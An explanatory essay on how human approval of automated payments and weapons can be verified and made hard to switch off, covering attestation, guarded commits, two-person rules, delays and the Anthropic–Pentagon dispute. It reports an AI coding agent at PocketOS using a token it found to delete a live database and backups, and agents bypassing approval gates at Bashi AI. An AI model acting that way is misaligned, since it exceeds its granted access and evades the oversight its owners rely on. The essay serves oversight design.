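| The console's code reaches the drone | Drone's box | 09:03:13.6 | 16:20:45.5 |

In the morning the order came 0.7 seconds before the missile left, so it could have caused the launch. The code's arrival also shows that the drone was in contact with that console. In the afternoon the missile left 1.2 seconds before the operator gave the order, so the order cannot have caused the launch. The drone may have fired by itself, and the operator may have pressed the button afterwards to hide that.

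The afternoon's times would have an innocent explanation if one clock was more than a second wrong, so inspectors would need to test both clocks against their own at each visit. A lawful attack could also look suspicious if jamming cut the link just after the order, because the console's code would never reach the drone.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

Many of the drones in Ukraine explode on impact, so nobody can recover a glass box from them. In Altmann's 2024 version of the scheme, such a drone sends its data to the control station just before it strikes, and the station computes and stores both hashes. This is weaker than the arrangement for reusable drones, because everything the inspectors receive has passed through the army's own station, and they can't compare two devices in different places. If jamming has cut the link, there may also be no data from the drone's last seconds.

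Altmann acknowledges that self-destructing weapons still need their own rules. The scheme as a whole was still a concept in 2024, 11 years after Gubrud and Altmann proposed it. Altmann listed simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating as remaining work, and no such test appears to have been published since. Cost is probably not the obstacle, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons.

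### What the boxes would miss

A weapon that the army never registered has no glass box, and its attacks leave no codes to inspect. Altmann would look for such weapons by observing military exercises, inspecting bases, and collecting reports from witnesses and the internet.

Kallenborn relies more heavily on clues that do not require the army's cooperation. A drone is suspicious if it reacts faster than any person could. A swarm of hundreds is also suspicious if it changes course together when something unexpected happens, although drones on a pre-programmed route can look coordinated too. Wreckage is good evidence if it shows that the drone had no means of receiving commands, but sophisticated military drones may encrypt or destroy their data.

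The boxes could also record a command that a machine entered. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, so they want a video of the operator's hands. The hash shows that nobody has altered the video since the attack, but not that the video was genuine, and faking a few seconds of hands on a console is far easier now than it was in 2013.

Finally, the operator may have pressed the button without thinking. Glass boxes on the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado would have confirmed that a person gave the order. They might have been more useful with the American F/A-18, where they would probably have recorded a launch with no order to fire before it.

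Gubrud and Altmann propose standards for the console that are meant to prevent thoughtless approval. The operator would have to take one deliberate action to select a target, at least when there was any ambiguity, and another to attack it. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. An army that uses software to find its targets would struggle to meet this last requirement.

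*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that a good console is not enough, because operators also need training and may trust the system too much or too little, a risk that AI makes worse. The glass-box record would at least give inspectors evidence to judge, such as whether the target was on the screen for only two seconds before the operator pressed the button.

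### Proving the clerk's approval to the bank

The wholesaler's bank faces the same problem when a machine enters commands. *Approve What, Exactly?* sets two conditions for a useful approval. Someone who takes over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the software carries out. In the paper's example, an agent asks its user to "reply yes to continue" in a chat window. That approval does not meet these conditions, because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it.

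A separate device is safer only if it displays the real action. *I-HITL* (2026) criticises an approval system from the identity company World on this point. The person approves in World's app, but the app shows a description that the agent wrote, and the resulting proof is not tied to that description. An agent could therefore show the clerk "£418 for stationery" and get approval for something else.

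*I-HITL* proposes a proof, which an outside service can check, that a person approved one exact message. At the wholesaler, a trusted display would show the clerk the payee, account number and amount, and the bank would pay only if the proof matched all three. A stronger version is designed to work even when a person tries to let the agent do the approving, as happened at Bashi AI.

Giving the clerk a key on a hardware token would not be enough to prove that she made the decision. The token prevents anyone from copying the key, but *Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. If the agent runs on the clerk's laptop, it might request a signature while she believes she is approving something else. Requiring her to check the details on the token's own screen would help only if she reads them.

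### How a machine can prove its settings

A system's owner can use attestation to show that the system is currently set to wait for a person. A protected chip, or a protected part of a processor, measures the software and settings and signs the result. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an ordinary log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer has sealed. The logbook may be accurate, but an outsider has to trust the crew who wrote it.

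Suppose the wholesaler's server contains such a chip. As the server starts, the chip receives a hash of each piece of software, including the file with the line `"send_payment": True`. It combines these hashes into a few values. The bank then sends the server a random number it has never used before. The chip signs this number and the values with a key that never leaves the chip.

The bank checks the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and the random number to confirm that the answer is new. It also compares the values with those it expects from the approved software, which engineers call reference values. If somebody has changed True to False, the values will not match.

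The comparison is useful only if someone the bank trusts has read the approved version and confirmed that the line makes the software wait for the clerk. Otherwise, a match proves only that the wholesaler is running the same unexamined program as before.

The measurement must also cover the setting. If the program reads its approval rule from a database after it starts, the rule can change while the measured values stay the same. A server can send Claude Code new managed settings while it is running, so measuring the program alone would not show whether an administrator had just allowed auto mode.

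Sokolov tested the basic procedure with a software imitation of the chip. An unchanged machine received the verdict "Attested". When Sokolov changed the value that stood for the AI model, the signature remained valid but the values no longer matched, and the verdict was "Contested". An old answer reused for a new random number received the verdict "Expired". When Sokolov attached a forged record of an action to a genuine signed answer, the check rejected the forgery because the answer included a hash of the action's real outcome. The test shows that the procedure works, but not how well real hardware would resist an attacker, because the chip was an imitation.

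In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's protected computing service so that an agent's developer could prove that a particular automatic check, or guardrail, was running when the agent produced an answer. The service's protected area measures the guardrail and its configuration, then loads the developer's private agent. Each answer comes with a signed statement that users can check themselves.

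The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, and verification failed every time. It also failed in all 100 trials where they altered the signed statement and all 100 where they altered the answer. With the protection, answers took 25% to 38% longer to produce, and the statement added about a tenth of a second. The protected server cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the small server that an unprotected agent could use. A bank could easily accept the delay and expense for large payments.

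Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. One of their guardrails ran exactly as promised but caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test.

A similar check can cover more of the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, its web search tool and its standing instructions with approved versions before the agent acts. Without a defence, attacks that replaced the agent's instructions failed in only 27% of tests. With the check, they failed in all of them. The check also blocked every attempt to secretly swap the model, an attack that had always worked without it.

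### A minute later, or on another machine

An attestation describes a machine's state at the moment the chip signed it. *RFC 9334*, a general design for these systems from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, acknowledges that this state may change immediately afterwards. Suppose the bank checks the wholesaler's server every hour. The server passes at 9:00. At 9:01 an administrator switches the gate off, the agent pays three invoices, and at 9:04 the administrator switches the gate back on. The server passes again at 10:00. Bashi AI's script needed only ten seconds to remove and restore its approval rule.

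The bank could narrow the gap by demanding a new attestation with every payment, as Jin and colleagues do with every answer. The administrator would then have to change the setting in the instant between the check and the payment. Another approach is to watch what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether their observed actions stay within the limits of their assigned jobs. An agent that paid without approval would fail such a check even if it had started with the right settings.

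Neither remedy helps if the payment comes from a machine the bank hasn't checked. The wholesaler could keep one correctly configured server for the bank to check, and all of that server's attestations would be true, while a second agent on a laptop in the warehouse sends payments with the clerk's login. The bank could close this gap by accepting only payment instructions signed by the server it has checked.

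Verification is harder for an arms inspector, who can't refuse to carry out an army's attacks. Baker and colleagues split the problem into verifying the activities that a state declares and searching for those it does not. For large AI data centres, they suggest measuring how much electricity the chips use and checking whether the declared work accounts for it. They also suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards to find data centres that a state has hidden. But these methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and a drone's targeting computer is far too small to find that way.

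The owner of an attested machine can also attack the chip. Researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel servers by observing the traffic between processor and memory, and anyone with such a key can sign false attestations. This risk is greater for oversight commitments than for most uses of attestation, because the suspected party usually has the machine in its own building. Rival states must also decide whose chips to trust. Sokolov concedes that attestation moves the need for trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever checks the results.

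### Attesting the action and its preconditions

The wholesaler's bank may not care which model or settings the agent uses if it can check the facts behind each payment. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes such a system, modelled on how institutions control powerful people. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, but nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning.

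Under this proposal, the agent has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. If it wants to pay the £4,180 invoice, it has to ask a separate program, the hub, which issues a random identifier for this payment and a list of the facts that somebody must confirm. The wholesaler might require three:

- The order system confirms that the goods arrived.
- An account-checking service confirms that the bank account belongs to the supplier.
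- The clerk's approval device confirms that she approved the payment.

Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent collects the answers but cannot forge them, because it does not have the signing keys. The hub checks that every signature is valid, that every answer belongs to this payment and has not expired, and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule and refuses the payment unless the rule allows it. An outsider with the stored answers can repeat the whole check and should reach the same result.

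In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent tries to release new software. The rule requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, approval from at least two reviewers, no unresolved reviewer comments, and a scan that found no serious security flaws. Human approval is one of several preconditions, and an organisation could leave it out, so keeping people involved is not the design's main purpose.

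This design still works if someone swaps the agent's model or changes its settings, as long as the hub controls the only way to act. The expiry time limits how old the evidence can be. If a check of the supplier's account is valid for five minutes, the account could still change within that time, but no one could use last month's check.

The hub can verify that a source signed an answer, but not that the answer is true. At Bashi AI, a code-review service would have confirmed the approvals that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. The hub also checks each action separately, so an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. The organisation sets the list of actions that need evidence. If the wholesaler runs the hub, it can take small payments off that list, so the bank would want to see the list as well as the answers. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a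 working prototype, but no measurements of how it performs against attackers.

### Inspectors, samples and insiders

Most arms control has relied on people visiting places and asking questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared sites, test materials for traces of chemical agents, and compare states' annual declarations with trade records. A member state can also request a surprise inspection of a site it suspects. Altmann would similarly let inspectors of autonomous weapons examine attacks picked at random or attacks that somebody has challenged, for instance because a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

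Random selection works well with the glass box because the army must hand over its hashes before it learns which records the inspectors will want. Suppose an army made 1,000 registered attacks and 20 of them had no human order. If inspectors examined 100 attacks at random, they would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only one attack had no human order, the chance would be 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose repeated violations but would probably miss a single one. These odds also assume that the inspectors would recognize a fake record.

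Inspectors can also use records to judge whether reviewers are paying attention. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining how often and why reviewers reject or correct the system's output, and reading individual cases closely. A high rejection rate is not necessarily good, since a reviewer could also reject things carelessly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests a more informative approach, which is to compare how often people overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. If tests show that the wholesaler's agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk rejects one in 900, she is missing most of the errors.

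Employees may know things that no record contains. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so that staff can identify false claims, and arranging regular in-person meetings so that the employer can't easily silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards might encourage them to speak. Inspectors could also interview people who don't intend to reveal anything and look for inconsistencies.

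These methods work best when a violation needs many accomplices. For example, Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a single administrator can switch off an approval gate in seconds without telling anyone. The most likely whistleblowers are the people who used to do the approving. A clerk who has received no payment requests for a week knows that something has changed, and so does a drone operator who sees a missile launch before giving the order.

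States often agree to much less than this. Uppsala University (2026) reported that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. But Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though those bans have no compliance measures. However, an army can't adopt a blinding laser by changing a software setting, and it may have more to gain from autonomous fire.

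### What the inspected party has to reveal

Armies and companies will resist a method that exposes their secrets, even if they are keeping their promises. The methods differ a great deal in how much they expose.

| Method | What the outsider receives | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the software | The code | Very little about how the system works |
| Glass box | Hashes and times, then the full records of selected attacks | The weapon's design and the records of all other attacks |
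| Attestation | Hashes of the software and settings, and details of the device | The private parts of the agent, if the system is designed to hide them |
| Signed preconditions | The facts behind each action and the rule applied | The agent's model, instructions and reasoning |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever people disclose | Anything outside the agreed questions, if people keep to them |

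The idea of committing to information without revealing it is older than autonomous weapons. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed it in 1990 for declaring where NATO and Soviet forces were deployed in Europe. A state would hand over codes and reveal the locations they stood for only when an inspector needed to check.

Gubrud and Altmann probably understate how much the glass box would reveal. They write that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the scheme stores the time of each order with them. The thief would learn how many attacks were ordered from each console and when, which an enemy could use to work out how busy a unit was.

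Attestation can also help an attacker. The IETF warns that attackers can target a device more easily if they know it runs a weak version of its basic software. Jin and colleagues' method keeps the agent private but requires a public guardrail, so a dishonest developer can keep testing ways around the guardrail until one works.

Releasing records late protects military secrets but also delays verification. Altmann would have an army release its records only when they no longer matter to the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. Until the first records were due, the army could keep attacking without human orders.

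## How can switching the human off be made difficult?

By the time records or inspections reveal that somebody switched off human approval, the agent has usually already paid or the drone has already fired. A company or an army can also make the switch harder to use. The furniture wholesaler could do this in five ways, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Method | What it takes to switch approval off | What can still go wrong |
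|---|---|---|
| Administrator-only setting | One administrator's login | The administrator acts alone, in seconds |
| Two-person rule | Two administrators who agree | Both give in to the same manager |
| Waiting period | A request, then a week's wait | Nobody reads the notice |
| Outsider's key | The bank's consent | The bank agrees without asking why |
| Physical part | A new payment terminal | Somebody keeps a spare in a drawer |

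The order of these methods can change with the details. For example, a terminal that a technician can swap in ten minutes is easier to undo than a setting with a seven-day wait. Companies that use coding agents mostly rely on administrator-only settings. None of these methods helps if the agent can pay without going through the approval gate, so the wholesaler has to prevent that first.

### Taking the bank login away from the agent

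A credential is something a program presents to prove that it may act, such as a password or token. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when a credential failed. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent searched the company's code, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and its backups with a single command. The hosting provider later recovered the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

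Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose keeping such credentials away from the agent. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for an irreversible action and checks for a valid approval before it acts. At the wholesaler, the £4,180 payment would go through four steps:

1. A transaction manager, which the agent does not control, opens a record for the payment and fixes the version of the payment policy that applies to it.
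2. The clerk sees the evidence that the policy requires, such as the invoice and the order, and approves, edits or rejects the payment.
3. The software adds her decision to a ledger that accepts only new entries, with hashes of the evidence and of the exact payment she approved.
4. The adapter, which alone has the bank login, compares the ledger entry with the payment it is about to make.

The adapter blocks a payment unless four conditions hold. The steps the software took must include the type of approval that the policy requires for that route. The decision must fall under the policy version fixed at the start. The payment's hash must match that of the payment the clerk approved, or of her corrected version if she edited it. If the decision came from an automatic rule or reused an earlier approval, it must meet the policy's conditions for doing so.

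A guarded commit is better than a prompt displayed by the agent's own program, because that program holds the bank login and only pauses before using it. If an administrator changes `"send_payment": True` to `False`, the program sends the money without pausing. With a guarded commit, the same change also removes the prompt, but then the clerk makes no decision, the ledger contains no approval, and the adapter does not pay. An attacker who takes over the agent can stop payments but cannot forge an approval.

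Keeping the policy version fixed also solves a problem with LangChain's gate. If a colleague raised the exemption limit during the clerk's review, the software could ignore the clerk's rejection. Under a guarded commit, the new limit would apply only to later payments.

The design depends on the agent not having access to the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest giving the adapter a short-lived token that works for one approved action, blocking the agent's network access to the bank, or running the agent's tools in a sandbox without credentials.

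The published tests cover only parts of the design. The researchers generated 999 artificial workflows, some of which lacked an approval gate, had the wrong kind, or had one on only some of the routes to the action. Their checker accepted every sound workflow and rejected every faulty one. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the item under review, the rebuilt record reproduced its hash. The researchers did not attack a working adapter or compare the design with a company's existing approval process.

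One of the paper's results shows that exemptions can be risky. A rule written for the study let short, supposedly low-risk translations skip review if they passed some automatic checks. In about 63% of the additional cases it exempted, the rule's decision differed from the one a person had originally made. Many of the differences may have been matters of style, but an adapter would have enforced this exemption as strictly as a good one.

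*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a related system, EffectMatch, by removing one check at a time. The paper reports that the system rejected all 20 approvals from the wrong source when every check was in place, and accepted all 20 when the check on the source was removed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes also checking that an approval is still current when the action takes place. If the clerk approved an invoice on Friday and lost her authority over the weekend, the payment would fail on Monday.

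A guarded commit moves the oversight setting but doesn't remove it. Anyone who can edit the adapter's policy can still exempt every payment, and anyone who controls the adapter can ignore the policy. The wholesaler therefore still has to protect the adapter and its policy, though together they are a much smaller system than the agent and all its tools.

### Two administrators and one manager

Letting more people switch approval off on their own makes the setting less safe. Suppose three administrators can each edit the adapter's policy alone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to switch approval off in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, compared with 5% for a single administrator.

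Requiring two of the three to agree reduces the chance to 0.7%. There are three possible pairs, and all three administrators might also agree:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

This figure is correct only if the administrators' decisions are independent. Suppose instead that they would never switch approval off on their own initiative, but there is a 10% chance each year that the finance director tells all three to do it to clear a backlog. Each has a 50% chance of giving in when told. Each administrator's overall chance of giving in is still 5% a year, but they are now more likely to give in at the same time.

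| Administrators who must agree | Chance if they decide independently | Chance if one manager presses all three |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| All three | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Under shared pressure, the two-person rule is about seven times weaker than the simple calculation suggests, and no better than having one administrator.

The US Air Force made the same mistake about independence. *Nuclear Command and Control*, Ross Anderson's chapter in a textbook on security engineering, describes how a plane mistakenly carried six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Five successive checks should have caught the error. If each check failed one time in ten, independently, all five would fail one time in 100,000. But people relied on one another's checks, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.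 Nobody noticed the warheads until the plane had sat unguarded on a runway for nine hours.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that American rules for handling nuclear weapons require two people who both know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

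Requiring everyone to agree offers more protection, because one person who resists the pressure can block the change. In 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 thought that American practice depth charges were a real attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The launch needed the consent of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If a company used this rule for ordinary changes, one administrator's holiday could hold up all of them. The wholesaler would probably do better to require two people to agree, including someone the finance director cannot dismiss or promote, such as somebody at the bank.

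### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

With an uneven delay, people can add oversight at once but have to wait before removing it. British gambling companies must apply a similar delay to customers' spending limits. Under the rules in the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, a lower limit takes effect immediately unless a technical failure prevents it, but a customer who wants a higher one must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request. The wait gives someone who is losing money time to reconsider.

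A delay can also protect against an impostor. Apple (2025) describes an iPhone feature that requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan before critical changes such as setting a new passcode. The owner of a stolen phone can use that hour to lock it. BGR's *Your iPhone Might Soon Enable An Anti-Theft Feature* adds that, away from a familiar location, the delay also applies to turning the feature off. Otherwise, a thief could avoid the wait by turning the feature off first.

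Suppose the wholesaler's agent can make payments under £1,000 without approval. With an uneven delay, an administrator could lower this limit to £500 immediately, but raising it to £5,000 would take seven days. The software would notify the clerk, the auditor and the bank as soon as somebody requested the increase. Shortening the delay would also take seven days. The script at Bashi AI that removed an approval rule and restored it ten seconds later could not have worked under this system.

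Notice of a change matters as much as the delay, and the people notified need a way to respond. One example is Compound, a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Compound's documentation, a proposed change goes through two days of review and three days of voting by holders of its COMP token. If it passes, it waits two more days in a time lock, a program with a minimum delay written into its code. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security company that audited the code, pointed out that the delay lets users withdraw from Compound if the administrators turn malicious or make a change the users dislike. Similarly, the wholesaler's bank could stop accepting the agent's payments before the new limit took effect.

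### A code that somebody else holds

In the early 1960s, aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs stood ready on runways in Germany and Turkey with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. A visiting American official asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and the official told him to shoot the bomb instead.

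President Kennedy then ordered technical controls for the 7,000 American nuclear weapons held by NATO commands. This led to the permissive action link, a device that prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code, which has to come from higher command. According to the Department of Defense, some weapons also destroy their own critical parts if they detect tampering. Removing the control from such a weapon is much harder than changing a setting, because the crew needs a code from someone else and the weapon physically resists tampering.

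Even these locks were weak for a time, though historians dispute how weak. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command disliked the new policy and kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at "00000000" until 1977. Anderson notes that others say this was only one of the codes involved. If Blair was right, the command accepted the lock and then defeated it, presumably because it feared that a missing code would prevent a launch.

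By the late 1970s, American planners reasonably worried that a Soviet strike might kill everyone who could issue the codes and leave the weapons intact but useless. One answer is secret sharing, which the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. It splits a code among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it.

Suppose the code is 7. Draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. Give the first person the height at step one, which is 10, the second person the height at step two, which is 13, and the third person the height at step three, which is 16. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One person alone cannot, because a line through a single point could start at any height. (Real systems use much larger numbers.)

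The wholesaler could give its bank the key that authorises changes to the adapter's policy. As a backup, it could split a second key among its finance director, its accountant and its solicitor, so that any two could authorise changes if the bank were unavailable. But two of those people serve the wholesaler's interests more than the bank's, so the backup somewhat weakens the protection.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

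A physical part can also fail to keep a control in place if it gets in people's way. Many industrial machines have interlocks, switches that stop the machine when somebody opens a guard. Workers defeat them by bridging the switch, removing the guard or inserting a spare part that makes the guard seem closed.

German researchers have twice asked safety experts how often workers defeat the safeguards on machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports estimates from the first survey that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. The second survey, of 839 people, ran from 2020 to 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German statutory accident insurance organisation (DGUV), gives its average estimates as 10% of machines with permanently defeated safeguards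 and 17.2% with temporarily defeated ones.

These figures are experts' impressions, not counts. The apparent improvement may not be real, because the earlier survey concentrated on metalworking while the later one covered many industries. In wood and metalworking companies, the later estimate was still 39.6% of machines. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in the country to defeated safeguards.

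Evidence suggests that people defeat controls that obstruct their work. In the later survey, 63.3% of the experts named finding and clearing faults among the tasks that most often led workers to defeat a safeguard, 52.1% named setting up the machine, and 51.1% named repairs. These tasks often require people to watch the machine move, and a closed guard can prevent that. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had modes that nobody could use without tampering.

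Workers also seem less likely to defeat safeguards that obstruct them less. In the later survey, 45.4% of the experts said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, which somebody has to open and close. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a person crosses a beam. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so convenience is probably not the whole explanation.

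The experts estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where they did not. A defeated safeguard had caused an accident at 36.8% of the companies with tolerant managers and 17.9% of those without. Tolerant managers may also buy worse machines, so stricter management would not necessarily close the gap.

The international standard for interlocks, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a summary of the previous edition by the interlock maker Fortress Safety, says that after taking basic precautions, the designer checks whether anybody would have a reason to defeat the interlock. If so, the designer tries to remove that reason before making the interlock harder to defeat. One way is to add a special mode for setting up the machine or finding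 faults. In such a mode, a machine might run slowly with the guard open while the operator holds down a button.

The wholesaler could look in the same way at why people switch approval off. If an engineer does it to test new software, she needs a test mode that sends no real money. If the finance director does it because 300 invoices arrive on the last day of the month, the clerk needs a colleague who can approve some of them. If a company only adds locks, staff may start paying invoices from a different program that has no approval step.

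### When the lock protects a mistake

Making a control hard to remove also makes it hard to repair. On 29 September 2021 Compound adopted a change to the way it distributed COMP tokens to users. Voters had approved the change by 729,781 votes to none, and nobody had noticed a bug in it. The software began giving some users far too many tokens, worth more than $90 million according to *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021).

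Within hours, a contributor proposed a way to stop the payouts. But the time lock that protected users from hasty changes also delayed any repair by at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. The contributor then cancelled the proposal because it would have broken other companies' software. A different repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Compound (2021) reported the following week that users had returned about 163,000 tokens and still held about 200,000, worth roughly $60 million at the time.

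Compound did have an emergency brake, a role called the Pause Guardian, which could immediately stop new deposits, borrowing, transfers and forced sales of collateral, but could not restart them. This is another uneven delay, and a sensible one. But the designers had to guess in advance which functions somebody might need to stop, and they left out the distribution of tokens. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Compound's founder as saying there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop it.

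At the wholesaler, a lock could likewise keep the clerk in place after better software became available. It could also delay the correction of a faulty approval rule for a week, during which the rule would block every payment to an honest supplier.

In an emergency, adding oversight is not always the safe choice. Stopping an agent's payments for a day usually does little harm, but it could be serious if a supplier is about to halt deliveries. Stopping withdrawals from a lending service may protect the service but leaves customers unable to reach their money. Compound did this in three of its markets during a financial squeeze and reopened two of them a day later, according to Omelchenko's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*. For an air defence crew with a missile approaching, waiting for approval may be the most dangerous option.

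### An override that expires

An emergency override can answer some of these objections if it is narrow, ends by itself and leads to a review. At the wholesaler, the clerk's manager and the outside accountant might together let the agent pay without the clerk's approval for four hours. The override would cover only existing suppliers whose bank details had not changed, up to a total of £20,000. The bank would get a notice when the override began. After four hours the adapter would require approval again, even if nobody restored the setting.

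The German survey suggests why automatic expiry matters. On 17.2% of machines, workers defeated a safeguard for a particular task and then restored it. On another 10%, they left it defeated, which also endangered people who did not know about it. An expiry time cannot prevent temporary defeats, but it can stop them from becoming permanent. The EU's rules for releasing a blocked trade also require the exception to be temporary.

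Powers to intervene can also expire. Compound's voters gave a small group the power to cancel malicious proposals. According to Tally, a site where the voters discuss and vote on changes, the group loses this power unless the voters periodically renew it. That is a better default than leaving an emergency power in force because nobody remembered to end it, although voters could start renewing it out of habit.

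For some weapons, even finding a second person would take too long. An army would have to grant the override in advance, for a named place, type of target and number of hours, and review each shot afterwards. The time limit would restrict how long a battery stayed in automatic mode, but the review could not undo a shot at a friendly aircraft.

An override does not help much with faulty rules. It can get an urgent payment to an honest supplier while the wholesaler waits to correct a bad rule, but the correction should still go through the normal delay. Otherwise staff could use an emergency to make a permanent change. Compound needed a broader emergency stop in 2021. An override that only let it skip the vote would also have let it install another untested change.

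Somebody who did not use the override should review each use and ask why people needed it. Two uses in a year, both while the clerk was in hospital, would suggest that the override works as intended. If staff use it on the last Friday of every month, the approval process cannot handle the wholesaler's normal workload, and the wholesaler should train a second approver before making the override harder to use.

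## Can laws and contracts hold the setting in place?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its systems. The dispute tested whether a supplier can use a contract to stop a powerful customer from removing human control, and so far the answer is no.

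### A ban that Anthropic could not enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic had already relaxed many of its usual restrictions for military customers. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to drop the rest and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

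No software enforced these two bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. A program in the military version gave each prompt a risk score, but the program could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon and let it fire on its own, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

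Anthropic seems to have offered one stronger arrangement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that in December 2025 the company's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time for permission to make an exception. This resembles the key that the furniture wholesaler's bank might hold. Michael described the proposal as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and a commander would understandably dislike having to call a company during an operation.

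### Who should decide

Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

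The government mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument deserves serious consideration because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and if every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders would have to plan around dozens of private policies. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

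The government also feared that Claude might stop working at a bad moment. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

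Anthropic's reasons were largely about what Claude could do. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

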